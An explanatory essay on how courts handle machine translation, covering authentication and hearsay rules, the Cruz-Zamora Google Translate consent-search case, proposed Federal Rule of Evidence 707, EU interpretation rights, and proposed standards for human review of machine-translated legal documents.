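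Under Rule 901, a party authenticates an item by offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party says it is. Suppose a company offers a letter in which a woman wrote "No autoricé la venta" ("I did not authorize the sale"), along with a machine translation that reads "I authorized the sale". A colleague who recognizes her signature can authenticate the letter, and a technician's certificate can authenticate the computer's output under Rule 902(13). Both would be telling the truth, because she wrote the letter and the software produced that sentence, even though the translation reverses her meaning.

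Such a certificate covers authenticity but not reliability, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* by Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules. Rule 901(b)(9) blurs the distinction by letting a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that it "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a 2025 memo warning the committee that abolishing the rule could cause problems for simpler machine records.

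Wahler (2018) found no federal or Florida guideline on how a party should prove that a document's translator was qualified, so anyone could lawfully do the work. Texas has a more detailed procedure, *Rule 1009. Translating a Foreign Language Document*, last amended in September 2025. At least 45 days before trial, a party must serve the original, the translation and a declaration in which a qualified translator states her qualifications and certifies that the translation is accurate. An opponent who objects should identify the inaccuracies and offer a correct version at least 15 days before trial. If nobody objects or submits a competing translation, the court must admit the translation, provided the document is otherwise admissible, and nobody may attack its accuracy.

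The most useful requirement here is to serve the original with the translation, because another translator can then compare them. But if a party serves its translation on the last permitted day, the opponent has 30 days to find the errors, and an opponent who cannot afford a translator may lose the right to complain. The translator also does not have to disclose whether she started from a machine's draft. If she did, and corrected 62.5% of its serious errors (the better of the two unaided rates in the experiments with planted errors), 37.5% would remain if the opponent hired nobody. If the opponent hired a translator who caught the same share of the rest, about 14% would remain (0.375 × 0.375).

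Williams v. State, an Indiana appeal from July 2026, is a good reason not to treat a signature as proof that someone checked the text. *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the opinion at length. Indiana requires court reporters to certify that their transcripts are correct. The transcript in Williams had wrong names and typing errors that changed the meaning of testimony. It also attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial court and an objection, presumably the defendant's, to the bailiff.

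The judges thought that generative AI "may have assisted" with the transcript, and told users of such tools to proofread. They did not find that the reporter had used AI, and a careless typist could have made some of the same mistakes. They also said the errors had complicated their review but not substantially impeded it. But the trial and the transcript were both in English, and any lawyer could see that an objection attributed to a bailiff was a mistake. A judge who cannot read the original has no such clue when a certified translation omits a "not".

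The other side can learn more by questioning the translator. Furman notes that Rule 702 applies when an expert uses AI to reach her conclusion. A lawyer can therefore ask the translator which program she used, how long she took, how much she changed and whether she compared every sentence. A court that kept the machine's draft could check some of her answers.

Requirements for admitting a translation in evidence don't help if officials act on it before a judge sees it. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), a post on the interpreter's blog The Professional Interpreter, recounts the arrest of a Palestinian construction worker in 2017. He had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police questioned him for several hours. Reportedly,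 no officer who knew Arabic had read the original before the arrest.

### The search of Omar Cruz-Zamora's car

*United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora* (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, 2018) describes in detail how a conversation through an app went wrong. At about 3 a.m. on 21 September 2017, state trooper Ryan Wolting stopped a car with a suspended registration. The driver, Cruz-Zamora, spoke very little English, and Wolting spoke no Spanish. Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on his patrol car's laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish on the screen and answered in Spanish or broken English.

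Wolting learned that Cruz-Zamora was from El Paso, was on his way to see an uncle in Kansas City and was driving his girlfriend's car. Wolting gave him a warning, said "Adios", and then asked more questions. Cruz-Zamora eventually said that he had $7,700 in the car to buy another car. According to Wolting, he then typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car" and pointed two fingers at his own eyes and then at the car. Cruz-Zamora replied "yeah, yeah go" and told him not to steal the money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

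Cruz-Zamora asked the court to suppress the drugs, which would stop the prosecution from using them as evidence. Police normally need a warrant for a search unless the person consents. The government must prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given". Cruz-Zamora testified that he had not understood that Wolting was asking for permission and had not believed he could tell Wolting to stop.

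Google Translate rendered "Can I search the car" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" "Buscar" means "to look for", so the sentence sounds like a request to look for the car. The usual verb for a police search would be "registrar".

Two professional interpreters testified. Johana Garcia had transcribed and translated the audio from the patrol car's camera. She said a Spanish speaker would not ask to search a car in quite those words, and that she might use Google Translate as a tool but never for a full conversation. Sara Gardner, who had reviewed the audio and video, said the Spanish was literally correct but was not the question Wolting had meant to ask. She counted nine times that Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand. Once, probably after a question about his driver's license, he asked, "Do you have a driver for the license?"

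The court also noted that Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English as "Can I find the car". This back-translation was the weakest part of the evidence. It introduced an error of its own, because "find" is not quite what "buscar" means. The test also depended on Google Translate still working as it had at the roadside months earlier, and Gardner had pointed out that Google used feedback from users to improve it.

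A bigger problem for the government was that nobody had kept a record of Wolting's questions. The camera had recorded Cruz-Zamora's answers, but not what Wolting typed or what Spanish appeared on the screen. Shortly before the apparent consent, Cruz-Zamora said something was in front of the car and he was going to look for it, then said he did not understand. Wolting typed again, and Cruz-Zamora replied, "Ah, okay. Yeah…yeah. Go. Yes." The court could not tell what he was agreeing to, or whether he thought he was obeying an order.

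The interpreters did not agree on everything. Garcia had translated "¿Cómo?" as "How?", while Gardner said it could also mean "What?" or "What do you mean?", which would be another sign of confusion. The lawyers could question both interpreters about this, but they could not ask the app why it had used "buscar".

Even if consent to a search was invalid, a court can admit the evidence under the good-faith exception if the officer reasonably relied on someone else's mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Google Translate" and the Law of Consent Searches* raises this as a related question. The government argued that the mistake was Google's, and that an officer who speaks no Spanish cannot judge a human interpreter's accuracy either. The second point is true, but a human interpreter can notice confusion, rephrase the question, and explain the choice of words in court.

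The court rejected the government's argument and, on 4 June 2018, suppressed the drugs. It said an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to learn a driver's name or destination, but not to obtain consent to a search without a warrant. Wolting had conceded that a live interpreter would be more reliable. He testified that he had not known one was available, though the court later wrote that he had acknowledged having other options.

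### Other searches and the evidence of understanding

A federal court in Texas had reached the opposite result a year earlier, in United States v. Salas Antuna. The officer used Google Translate to learn how to ask for consent and said "Puedo buscar?" while pointing to his eyes and the vehicle. The Texas court accepted that the phrase was not a precise translation but applied the good-faith exception. However, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas pointed out that the officer had also asked in English, and the driver had responded by opening the trunk.

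Consent can survive a bad translation if other evidence shows that the person understood the request. Courts have long used such evidence when there is a language barrier. In a 1995 case that the Kansas court discussed, the driver had answered other questions sensibly and agreed to a search after reading a request in Spanish. In a 2005 case, an expert testified that a Mandarin speaker could not understand simple English questions, but the woman said in a recorded call from jail that the police had wanted to look in the back of the car and she had let them.

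The Professional Interpreter describes a Pennsylvania case in which a state trooper and a driver, Vismani Canales Carmenates, showed little sign of understanding each other as they passed a phone back and forth and spoke into Google Translate in December 2018. Google Translate left some of the driver's long answers untranslated and turned part of another into "see a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat". The trooper had professionally translated Spanish consent forms in his car but did not use them. A court suppressed the evidence, and the Pennsylvania Superior Court affirmed in December 2021.

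Both of these searches took place before apps used today's language models, and a current model might well choose "registrar". That would strengthen a prosecutor's argument that the officer's reliance was reasonable. But an officer would still need to save the text in both languages to show what question appeared on the screen. For someone who can read it, a consent form professionally translated in advance would be safer still.

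### Whether the English belongs to the speaker or the interpreter

Cruz-Zamora's recorded answers reached the court through an interpreter who could testify about them. In other cases, the prosecution wants an officer who understood only the English version to tell the jury what a suspect said. An officer who speaks the suspect's language is in a better position than one who used an app and knows only what it produced. The Colorado Bar Association's *Interpreters — Rule 604* explains that under the state's rule, a detective who was part of the conversation may translate it on the witness stand without being a certified interpreter.

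The problem is hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party uses to prove that its content is true. Courts usually exclude hearsay, but the prosecution can use a defendant's own statements against him. The officer can therefore repeat the English translation if it counts as the defendant's statement, but the prosecution may have to call the interpreter if it counts as the interpreter's.

In United States v. Nazemian (1991), the federal appeals court for the western states treated the interpreter as the speaker's mouthpiece, or "language conduit". An undercover agent could therefore testify about conversations with the defendant even though the interpreter did not testify. The court considered who had supplied the interpreter, any motive the interpreter had to mislead, the interpreter's skill, and whether later events were consistent with the translation.

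In United States v. Charles (2013), the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia came to a different conclusion. A customs officer had questioned the defendant, a Haitian Creole speaker, through a telephone interpreter and later told the jury what she had supposedly said. The court held that the officer was repeating the interpreter's words, and that those words were testimonial, meaning roughly that they came from questioning aimed at producing evidence. The defendant therefore had a Sixth Amendment right to cross-examine the interpreter. Her conviction still stood, because her lawyer had not objected at trial and the error was not plain under the law then.

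Applying the Nazemian factors to a police officer's app gives a mixed result.

| Factor | How it might apply to an app |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the interpreter | The police did, which weighs against admission |
| Motive to mislead | Software has none, but it can still be wrong |
| Skill | The court would need test results for the same language, kind of speech and version of the app |
| Later events | Conduct such as opening a trunk may support the translation |

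The second factor, motive, would make an app look better than it should, because an app has none. It makes sense to ask whether a human interpreter might favour the police, but most of the machine errors described earlier came from misheard words and lost context.

If a court followed Charles, it would have no interpreter to call when a machine did the translating. Many American courts hold that output generated by a machine alone is not hearsay, because no person made a statement. In United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado (2015), the court that decided Nazemian held that an automatically generated marker on a Google Earth map was not hearsay. If a court took the same approach to translation, a defendant could have a right to cross-examine a certified interpreter but no comparable right when an app did the translating.

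This analogy is weak, however, because translating what a person said into English involves much more interpretation than placing a map marker from coordinates. Scholars disagree about whether machines can count as witnesses for this purpose. A defendant could try the same sentence in the app again, but the software may have changed since the conversation, and an exact test requires the original audio or text.

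### Proposed Rule 707

Federal rule-makers have been considering a rule that could apply to some of these cases. Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI but may not cover a witness who only ran the software and reports its output, and the new rule would close that gap. The version published for comment in August 2025, in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, would have applied Rule 702's reliability tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, but only if the same evidence would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

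The advisory committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposed rule, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Some commentators objected that the rule would cover routine evidence such as location data, and that the cost of experts would favour richer parties. In May 2026, the committee narrowed the wording to "artificial intelligence" but decided not to publish the new version yet.

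The committee then held expert panels in Boston on 15 October. Panelists struggled to distinguish AI-generated material from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). The rule's prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" their AI rules, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

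Neither the revised draft nor its explanatory note mentions translation. The draft could still cover machine translation, because a human who translates evidence normally has to qualify as an expert. The definition of AI includes systems that make predictions "influencing real or virtual environments", and modern translation systems work by predicting words. But a party could argue that a translation app is ordinary software rather than AI, a distinction the Boston panelists found difficult.

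If the revised rule applied, the party offering the translation would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests that found a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges should consider whether the system worked in conditions like those of the case, what records it keeps and whether independent evaluators have tested it. A good score on clear studio recordings would therefore be weak evidence that the system accurately translated a disputed conversation that took place beside a highway.

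The rule would probably add very little for documents. A translator who can explain why the English is accurate could testify under Rules 604 and 702, or provide her own translation. She could do the same with a recorded conversation. The rule would matter most when no record of the original words survives, and test results might then be the only evidence of accuracy.

But a low average error rate is weak evidence about a sentence that someone has challenged. Suppose a system gets one sentence in 200 wrong, and that the affected party challenges 90% of the wrong sentences but also 1% of the correct ones. The probability that a challenged sentence is wrong is

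0.005 × 0.9 / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 31%

A judge who relied on the published figure alone would put the chance of an error at 0.5%. The gap between that figure and the real chance depends on how well people notice errors and how often they complain falsely, and many people could not notice 90% of errors. Still, a specific complaint should prompt the court to check that sentence, whatever the system's average error rate.

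Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, instead proposes expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, so that the existing exceptions would determine which ones a court admits. In the abstract of his forthcoming article, which Legal Theory Blog reproduces in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying about what ChatGPT concluded. Furman reports that the committee doubts that the hearsay rule applies, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

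Bellin's proposal would give a defendant a clearer objection to an officer who repeats an app's English translation. A prosecutor could reply that the app only relayed the speaker's words, so courts would again have to choose between the reasoning in Nazemian and Charles. The abstract does not discuss translation, and an exception designed for reliable records might admit an app's output without anyone comparing it with the original.

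The revised Rule 707 would not fully solve the cross-examination problem either, because a party might be able to present AI output to the jury without an expert once the judge had admitted it. The draft note suggests that opponents could challenge the output with test data, other experts or inconsistent outputs, and that judges should consider warning jurors that machines make mistakes. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a group that represents corporate defendants and their lawyers, asks whether a party can meaningfully test such evidence at trial with no expert to question. In a translation dispute, the most useful person to question would usually be someone who has compared the original with the translation.

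### Testimony during the hearing

Machine interpreting in the courtroom conflicts most directly with Rule 604, because software cannot take an oath. In proceedings that the US government brings in federal court, the Court Interpreters Act also calls for a certified interpreter, or an otherwise qualified one if no certified interpreter is reasonably available.

A court might try to satisfy the oath requirement by swearing in a person who supervises the machine. A technician could promise to operate it properly, but could not promise a true translation. An interpreter who silently monitored it could vouch only for the answers she had managed to check. The oath would make more sense in consecutive mode, where the interpreter approves each translated answer before anyone hears it, because she would be adopting the English as her own translation.

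If a lawyer disputed the machine's translation of an answer, an engineer could describe how often the software makes mistakes but usually could not explain why it had dropped "no" from that answer. The lawyer would also have to notice the problem in time to object at trial, because American appeal courts give much less help to a party who did not object then, as in Charles.

### The European duty of quality

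Directive 2010/64/EU gives people accused of crimes in the European Union a right to interpretation and to a written translation of essential documents, including charges, judgments and decisions to detain someone. Both must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, so that the accused know the case against them and can defend themselves. The accused must also be able to complain if the quality is too poor for that. The directive does not prohibit machine translation or set a maximum error rate.

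If an indictment alleges a robbery on 13 June but the accused receives a machine translation that gives the date as 3 June, she may spend weeks finding witnesses for the wrong day. She has no reason to use her right to complain until someone mentions the correct date.

The European Court of Human Rights held in Kamasinski v. Austria (1989) that a state may have to do more than appoint an interpreter and also check whether the interpretation is adequate, if the authorities have notice of a problem. A court that knows its software sometimes drops negatives could arguably be on notice, but the judgment referred to notice in the particular circumstances, so a general warning may not be enough.

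The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2021 in IS (C-564/19), a Hungarian case. Police had questioned a Swedish citizen through a human interpreter, and the national court did not know how they had chosen the interpreter, whether anyone had checked the interpreter's skills, or whether the interpreter and the suspect had understood each other. The Court of Justice held that EU law bars a court from convicting someone in his absence if inadequate interpretation kept him from learning of the accusation in a language he understood. The same applies if the court cannot determine how good the interpretation was and so cannot establish that he knew the accusation.

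By the same reasoning, a defendant convicted in his absence could object to the conviction if he was told about the accusation through a machine and nobody can now determine what he was told. A qualified translator can compare a written indictment with its machine translation even years later. To allow the same check on a spoken explanation, the police would need a recording of both the officer's words and the machine's output.

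## What kind of human review would be enough?

For a court order, a sworn statement or a piece of evidence, a qualified translator should compare every sentence of the machine's draft with the original. A second translator should then translate the decisive passages without seeing the draft. The court should test its reviewers by planting errors in some drafts, because otherwise it cannot know how many they miss. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure as a whole. There is no good evidence that any form of review is enough for live testimony.

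One ordinary check leaves too many errors. If a draft contains ten consequential errors, a translator who catches 62.5% of them misses about four. At 90.6%, the best rate at Leiden, she misses about one. But that rate depended on highlights that the researchers had partly added by hand, and van Tellingen and colleagues found that none of their aids improved overall quality compared with ordinary post-editing.

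| Choice | Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A translator trained in legal translation | Partly tested, on revision rather than post-editing |
| Material | The original text, or the recording for speech | Tested for text, reasoned for recordings |
| Coverage | Every sentence | Reasoned from detection rates |
| Separate passes | Negations, numbers, names and legal terms | Reasoned, though researchers have tested software for numbers |
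| Decisive passages | A fresh translation by someone who has not seen the draft | Reasoned |
| Second reviewer | Someone whose knowledge differs from the first reviewer's | Partly tested |
| Log | The draft, the final text and every change | Reasoned |
| Disclosure | Who compared what with the original | Reasoned |
| Challenge | A free check of any disputed passage | Reasoned |

### Who checks, and against what

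The American Translators Association's *Revision and Its Kin* recommends that a reviser be at least as qualified as the translator, in both the languages and the subject. A machine has no qualifications to compare with the reviser's, so a court has to set the level itself. A reasonable minimum is certification in the language pair plus training in legal translation, which was associated with better results when institutional translators revised a legal text. For a medical report in an injury claim, the reviewer also needs to know the medical terms or have someone to ask.

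The reviewer must have the original. Earlier experiments found that people who edit a machine translation without seeing the original produce worse results, as Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) note in *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*. For speech, the original is the recording, and the reviewer should check the transcript against it before checking the translation.

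Checking only a sample of sentences is a good way to estimate how often the machine makes errors, but a poor way to correct any particular document. If a translator checks a random tenth of a document and catches 62.5% of the errors there, she catches about 6% of all the errors in it, and more than nine of every ten consequential errors would remain.

Translators may also need to change their habits when they post-edit machine output. For translators checking their own drafts, *Self-Revision*, by Mossop, Hong and Teixeira, sets the minimum at a full rereading of the translation, not scanning or spot checks. Comparison with the original is optional, depending on the time available and the translator's confidence in the translation's accuracy. That may be reasonable for someone who has just worked through the original sentence by sentence, but comparison is essential for a post-editor, who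 has not.

### Negations, numbers, names and terms

After the full comparison, the reviewer should go through the document again for the small items that can decide a case. In a statement such as "Nunca firmé el contrato y no recibí los $500 hasta el 3 de junio" ("I never signed the contract and did not receive the $500 until 3 June"), she would mark "nunca", "no", "$500" and "3 de junio", then find the match for each in the English. She has to start from the Spanish, because a missing "not" leaves nothing to mark in the English. A second pass, from the English back to the Spanish, would catch negatives that the machine added.

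Software can do part of the review. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on manuals for farm machinery, reports that rule-based programs find errors in numbers and units with high precision, meaning that most of their alarms are right, though they may still miss some errors. The same approach could flag a hearing notice that gives the date as 3 June in English and 13 June in Spanish.

Negation is harder to check automatically. Spanish often uses two negative words where English needs one, as in "No vi a nadie" ("I saw nobody"), so a program that only counted them would raise false alarms. Quality estimation doesn't reliably catch negation errors either. According to *INVAR-Agri*, a strong model missed removed negations and reversed meanings in a test designed to expose its weaknesses. In a 2021 competition to detect critical errors in translation between English and German, the best system scored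 0.55 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Newer systems may do better, but for now a person should do the negation pass.

The reviewer should check who did what to whom as well as the spelling of names, since a correctly spelled name can still appear in a sentence that accuses the wrong person. She also needs a list of court-approved translations of legal terms, so that "warrant" on page 3 does not become "court order" on page 40.

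Separate passes give the reviewer one narrow question at a time, which should make her less likely to skim. But no experiment described here tested separate passes on translations, and errors would still be rare in a pass that checks only negatives, since nearly all of them will be right. A court should therefore measure the benefit before relying on it.

### Translating the decisive passages again

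A few sentences often matter far more than the rest. In an asylum statement, they might describe who attacked the applicant, when it happened and whether she was alone. A second translator should translate these sentences from the original without seeing the machine's version, to avoid being influenced by its wording, and then compare the two. The translator may also make errors, but is unlikely to make the same ones as the machine, so most serious errors by either should show up as differences between the two versions.

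Choosing which passages a person should check is difficult. A lawyer who reads only the English may not realize that "we went to the police station" matters, because the conflict with another statement appears only in the original, which says "I went." Someone who can read the original and knows what the case is about should therefore choose the passages, and each party should be able to add more. If nobody can say in advance which sentences matter, the court should have a person translate the whole document.

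### What a second reviewer adds

Two reviewers ought to catch many more errors than one, but only if they miss different errors. The experiment by Sarti and colleagues makes it possible to estimate how far they do. The six translators who worked without highlights took 34 of their 78 chances to correct a seeded error and missed 44, or 56%. If their misses were independent, two of them would both miss an error

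(44/78)² ≈ 32%

of the time.

The published results give the share of translators who corrected each error, which is enough to count how often two of them actually missed the same one. Six translators form 15 pairs. If *m* of the six missed an error, both members of m(m − 1)/2 pairs missed it.

| Translators who missed the error | Number of such errors | Pairs who both missed each one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
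| 6 | 3 | 15 | 45 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **13** | | **77** |

The six people form 15 pairs, so with 13 errors there are 195 combinations of pair and error. Both people missed the error in 77 of these (39%), so two reviewers would catch about 61% of errors between them, rather than the 68% expected if they missed errors independently. By the same method, three would catch 68%. All six together would still have left three errors uncorrected.

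Those three errors were all wrong acronyms. Excluding the experiment's four acronym errors, both members of a pair missed an error 16% of the time, close to the 15% expected if they missed errors independently. So a second reviewer seems to help about as much as independent checking would predict with errors missed through inattention, but hardly at all with errors that neither reviewer knows enough to recognize. A court would gain more from adding a reviewer with different knowledge than one with the same training.

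These figures are rough because three of the six translators worked into Italian and three into Dutch. Nine of the 15 pairs therefore mix the two languages, and the published results do not separate the languages. In a court, both reviewers would read the same translation. If an error was much harder to spot in one language, the mixed pairs make the overlap look smaller than it would be for two people working in the same language.

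The calculation also assumes that both people start from the machine's draft, but the second usually receives the first person's corrected version, which looks finished. Zouhar and colleagues studied this arrangement with English texts, including a lease, that 13 machine systems had translated into Czech. Fifteen professionals edited the translations, and 17 others then revised the edited versions.

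The researchers measured how much each group changed by scoring the similarity between versions, with 1 meaning identical. The average score was 0.73 between the starting text and the first editors' version, and 0.93 between that version and the revised one. They concluded that the first round had dealt with most of the errors and that further rounds bring diminishing returns. However, similarity measures the amount of changed text, not the number of serious errors. Restoring a lost "not" changes only a few letters, so the score could be high whether the revisers restored it or overlooked it.

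More worryingly, the researchers also gave the revisers some machine output that nobody had edited. The revisers changed less of it than the first group had when editing output from the same system: the similarity between the text before and after editing was 0.92 for the revisers and 0.80 for the first group. The revisers had instructions to fix only real errors, not matters of taste, which could explain much of the gap. They also knew that some texts might be unedited. Still, people may correct less when they think a text is nearly finished, so a court should tell its second reviewer exactly what has happened to the text, and should not call it "checked".

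### What the ISO standards require

Translation companies already follow two International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards relevant to these choices: ISO 17100 for human translation and ISO 18587 for post-editing.

ISO 17100 requires a second person to revise every translation, according to *ISO Blog 17100 Translation Services Review*, from the UK's Association of Translation Companies. The standard excludes post-edited machine output and interpreting.

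ISO 18587 covers post-editing, which ISO 17100 leaves out. ISO (2017) defines full post-editing as producing a text comparable to a human translation, and light post-editing as producing one that is merely comprehensible. A court needs full post-editing. The standard sets requirements for the post-editor's competence, and its process ends with a project manager verifying that the work meets the specifications. Its list of stages does not include revision by a second translator. A project manager who does not know Spanish can confirm that a file is complete and on time, but cannot check whether the translation has dropped a "no".

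| | ISO 17100 (2015) | ISO 18587 (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The original text | The machine's draft and the original text |
| First person | Translates and checks her own work | Post-edits the draft |
| Second person | Compares the translation with the original | No separate revision stage |
| Interpreting | Excluded | Not covered |

As a result, a human translation may get a more thorough check than a machine translation of the same document. ATC describes a debate among translation companies over whether post-editing should count as revision or as the first translation. If it counts as revision, one person is enough. The seeded-error experiments support treating it as a first translation, because post-editors without highlights left many serious errors uncorrected.

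In ISO 17100, a review, unlike a revision, is a "monolingual examination" of the translation, according to the definitions quoted in EditFast's *Translated Text Polishing Editing and Proofreading Services*. A contractor could therefore supply the "human review" that a court had ordered without reading the original. ISO (2021) acknowledges in its vocabulary of translation terms that people use "revision", "editing", "proofreading" and "review" interchangeably. A court can avoid this problem by specifying that a qualified translator must compare every sentence with the original and correct the errors.

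ISO is revising its post-editing standard. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, reports that the new version will follow the structure of ISO 17100, put more emphasis on risk assessment, and help project managers decide whether a text is suitable for post-editing. DIN (2026), the German standards body, is taking comments on the draft until 11 November, so the October publication Crossley expected now looks too early. The revision will not help with a machine interpreter in a hearing, and the 2025 draft of ISO's interpreting standard explicitly excludes interpreting by AI, according to the European Commission.

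Certification under ISO 18587 is useful evidence that a company follows an orderly process, but a court would still have to find out how many errors the company's post-editors miss.

### A log, a notice and a way to object

The court should keep the original, the machine's draft, the name and version of the software, each reviewer's changes and the final text. Another translator can later use these records to tell whether an error came from the machine or a person, and to find other documents with the same mistake.

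Working time is less useful to record. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between how fast translators worked and how much they improved the text, so a court should not assume that its slowest reviewer is the most careful. Timing software also does not reliably distinguish thinking from time away from the task. In the Czech experiment, it recorded as much as 1,482 seconds per word, and the researchers attributed such values to breaks and distractions.

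A disclosure notice should state how the translation was produced and checked, for example: "A machine produced the first draft of this translation. A certified legal translator compared every sentence with the English original." It should also name the translator and explain how to ask for a correction. A general warning such as "This document may contain errors" gives the reader nothing to act on. Spulak recommends that a professional legal translator write these notices, and that the notices mention the right to ask for a human interpreter or translator. For in-person conversations, Spulak wants courts to get informed consent before using a machine. Spulak also cites a task force on AI in interpreting, which recommends letting people switch from the machine to a human at any time.

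A complaint procedure needs more than an email address. At a minimum, Spulak wants it to cover:

- how to file a complaint, and who decides it
- what information that person will consider, and how people can submit evidence
- what redress is available, and how people learn the outcome

Spulak also points out that the court needs a way to get a copy of the transcript after a live conversation. Without a transcript of the DUI exchange at the California counter, an investigator would have had only the memories of two people who may not have understood each other.

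Most people cannot tell when a translation is wrong, so the court should make it easy to complain but not rely on complaints to find errors. Anyone who questions a passage should be able to have it compared with the original, for free, by a translator who did not work on it. If someone missed a hearing because the translated notice gave the wrong date, the redress should include reopening the case. If the court discovers an error itself, it should try to find everyone who received the same text and tell them. Spulak adds that people who do not use the complaint procedure should keep their other rights, such as the right to appeal.

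### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A court can measure its reviewers' detection rate by giving them translations with seeded errors and counting how many they correct. How many errors it needs depends on what it wants to claim. If a reviewer misses a share *q* of serious errors, and each is an independent test, the probability that she catches all of *n* seeded errors is (1 − q)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that she misses fewer than 5%, the court needs a perfect score on enough errors to make that result unlikely for someone who misses 5%:

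0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049

She must therefore catch 59 out of 59 errors. To claim that she misses fewer than 1%, she must catch 299 out of 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 0.05. If she misses one, the court needs a larger test. Catching 92 out of 93 would be enough to support the 5% claim.

This standard is very strict. A reviewer who catches 98% of errors would pass the test with 59 errors only about 30% of the time. One with the 90.6% rate from Leiden would pass about three times in a thousand, and one at 62.5% practically never. So no group in the seeded-error experiments would be likely to pass, even with highlights. The standard is still reasonable for documents in which one error could decide a case, because a reviewer who misses 5% of errors has only a 60% chance of catching all the consequential errors in a draft that contains ten.

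Smaller tests are still useful. If a reviewer catches 27 of 30 planted errors, her true rate probably lies between about 74% and 97%. That range is too wide to justify relying on her alone to review a translated indictment, but the test would distinguish her from a colleague who catches 15.

Courts should test individuals as well as teams. When Minder and colleagues graded the errors left after post-editing, all the critical ones were in one translator's text, although that translator's group had overall results close to the other group's. An average across ten reviewers could hide one person whose files all need checking again. If two reviewers normally work in sequence, the court should also test them that way, because their combined detection rate cannot be calculated from their individual rates.

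The best source of test errors is the court's own log of mistakes that the machine made and a reviewer missed. A test with 59 errors, only five of them lost negations, provides little evidence about whether reviewers catch lost negations. To support a separate claim that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of errors in each of four categories (negations, numbers, names and legal terms), the test would need 59 errors of each type, or 236 in all.

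The main drawback is the time required. Sarti and colleagues placed 13 errors in 6,759 words. At the same density, a test with 59 errors would need about 30,700 words. Editing machine drafts in the Czech experiment took an average of 5.83 seconds per word, so each reviewer would need about 50 hours for this test and about 250 hours for one with 299 errors. Placing the errors as densely as at Leiden would cut the 59-error test to about 10 hours, but reviewers who meet an error every few lines are likely to be more alert than usual. A court could instead spread the 59 errors over a year, with one test file of about 2,600 words a month.

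Errors planted to test reviewers must never reach a real case. If a court put a false date in a live hearing notice, even intending to correct it later, it would risk someone's home or liberty to test its staff. It should use invented files, or closed ones with the personal details removed, and assign them like any other work so that reviewers don't recognize them as tests. The court should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not when.

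Finished test files should go to an auditor and never reach the clerk who sends documents out. The court should also keep them out of its translation memory, a database of earlier sentences and their translations that software offers for reuse, because an error planted in a test file could reappear months later in a real order. For the same reason, the court should keep test files out of any text it uses to train its translation system.

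### How much review each use needs

The table shows the minimum human review that seems defensible for each use. These minimums are judgments based on the evidence above, because nobody has compared these levels of review in a court.

| Use | Least review | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| General information, such as opening hours and directions | One qualified translator compares each page before publication; unedited output only for brief exchanges at a counter | A notice that a machine was used, and a regular sample check |
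| Filings, such as forms and personal statements | One legal translator compares every sentence and makes the separate passes; a second translates the decisive passages afresh | Someone goes through the final version with the person in her own language before she signs; the original stays in the file |
| Orders and notices of rights | Full comparison, separate passes and a second reviewer who also compares every sentence | The recipient gets both languages side by side and a way to ask questions |
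| Evidence | Full comparison, separate passes and a fresh translation of every decisive or disputed passage | Both sides get the original or recording; the translator is available for questioning |
| Live testimony | A qualified human interpreter, not a machine with a monitor | A recording of the witness and the interpreter |

The category should depend on the content, so a web page that gives the deadline for answering a lawsuit belongs with notices of rights.

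This much review may cost as much as human translation. The timings of both methods in the Czech experiment give this objection some support.

| Method | First person, seconds per word | Second person, seconds per word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine draft, edited and then revised | 5.83 | 3.33 | 9.16 |
| Human translation, then revised | 6.00 | 3.37 | 9.37 |

Using machine translation saved only about 2% of the time. If a translator also translated a tenth of the text from scratch, at six seconds a word, the total would rise to 9.76 seconds a word, more than the revised human translation took. These times are averages over the 13 machine systems, and individual translators varied so much that small differences mean little.

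Newer machines produce better drafts, so correcting them may now save more time. In the Boston hospital study, correcting ChatGPT-4o's output took less than half as long as translating from scratch. Even with a second linguist who took as long as the first, the work would have taken less time than a single unrevised human translation. But 75-word hospital instructions are easier to check than a contract, so a court should time its own work before counting on similar savings.

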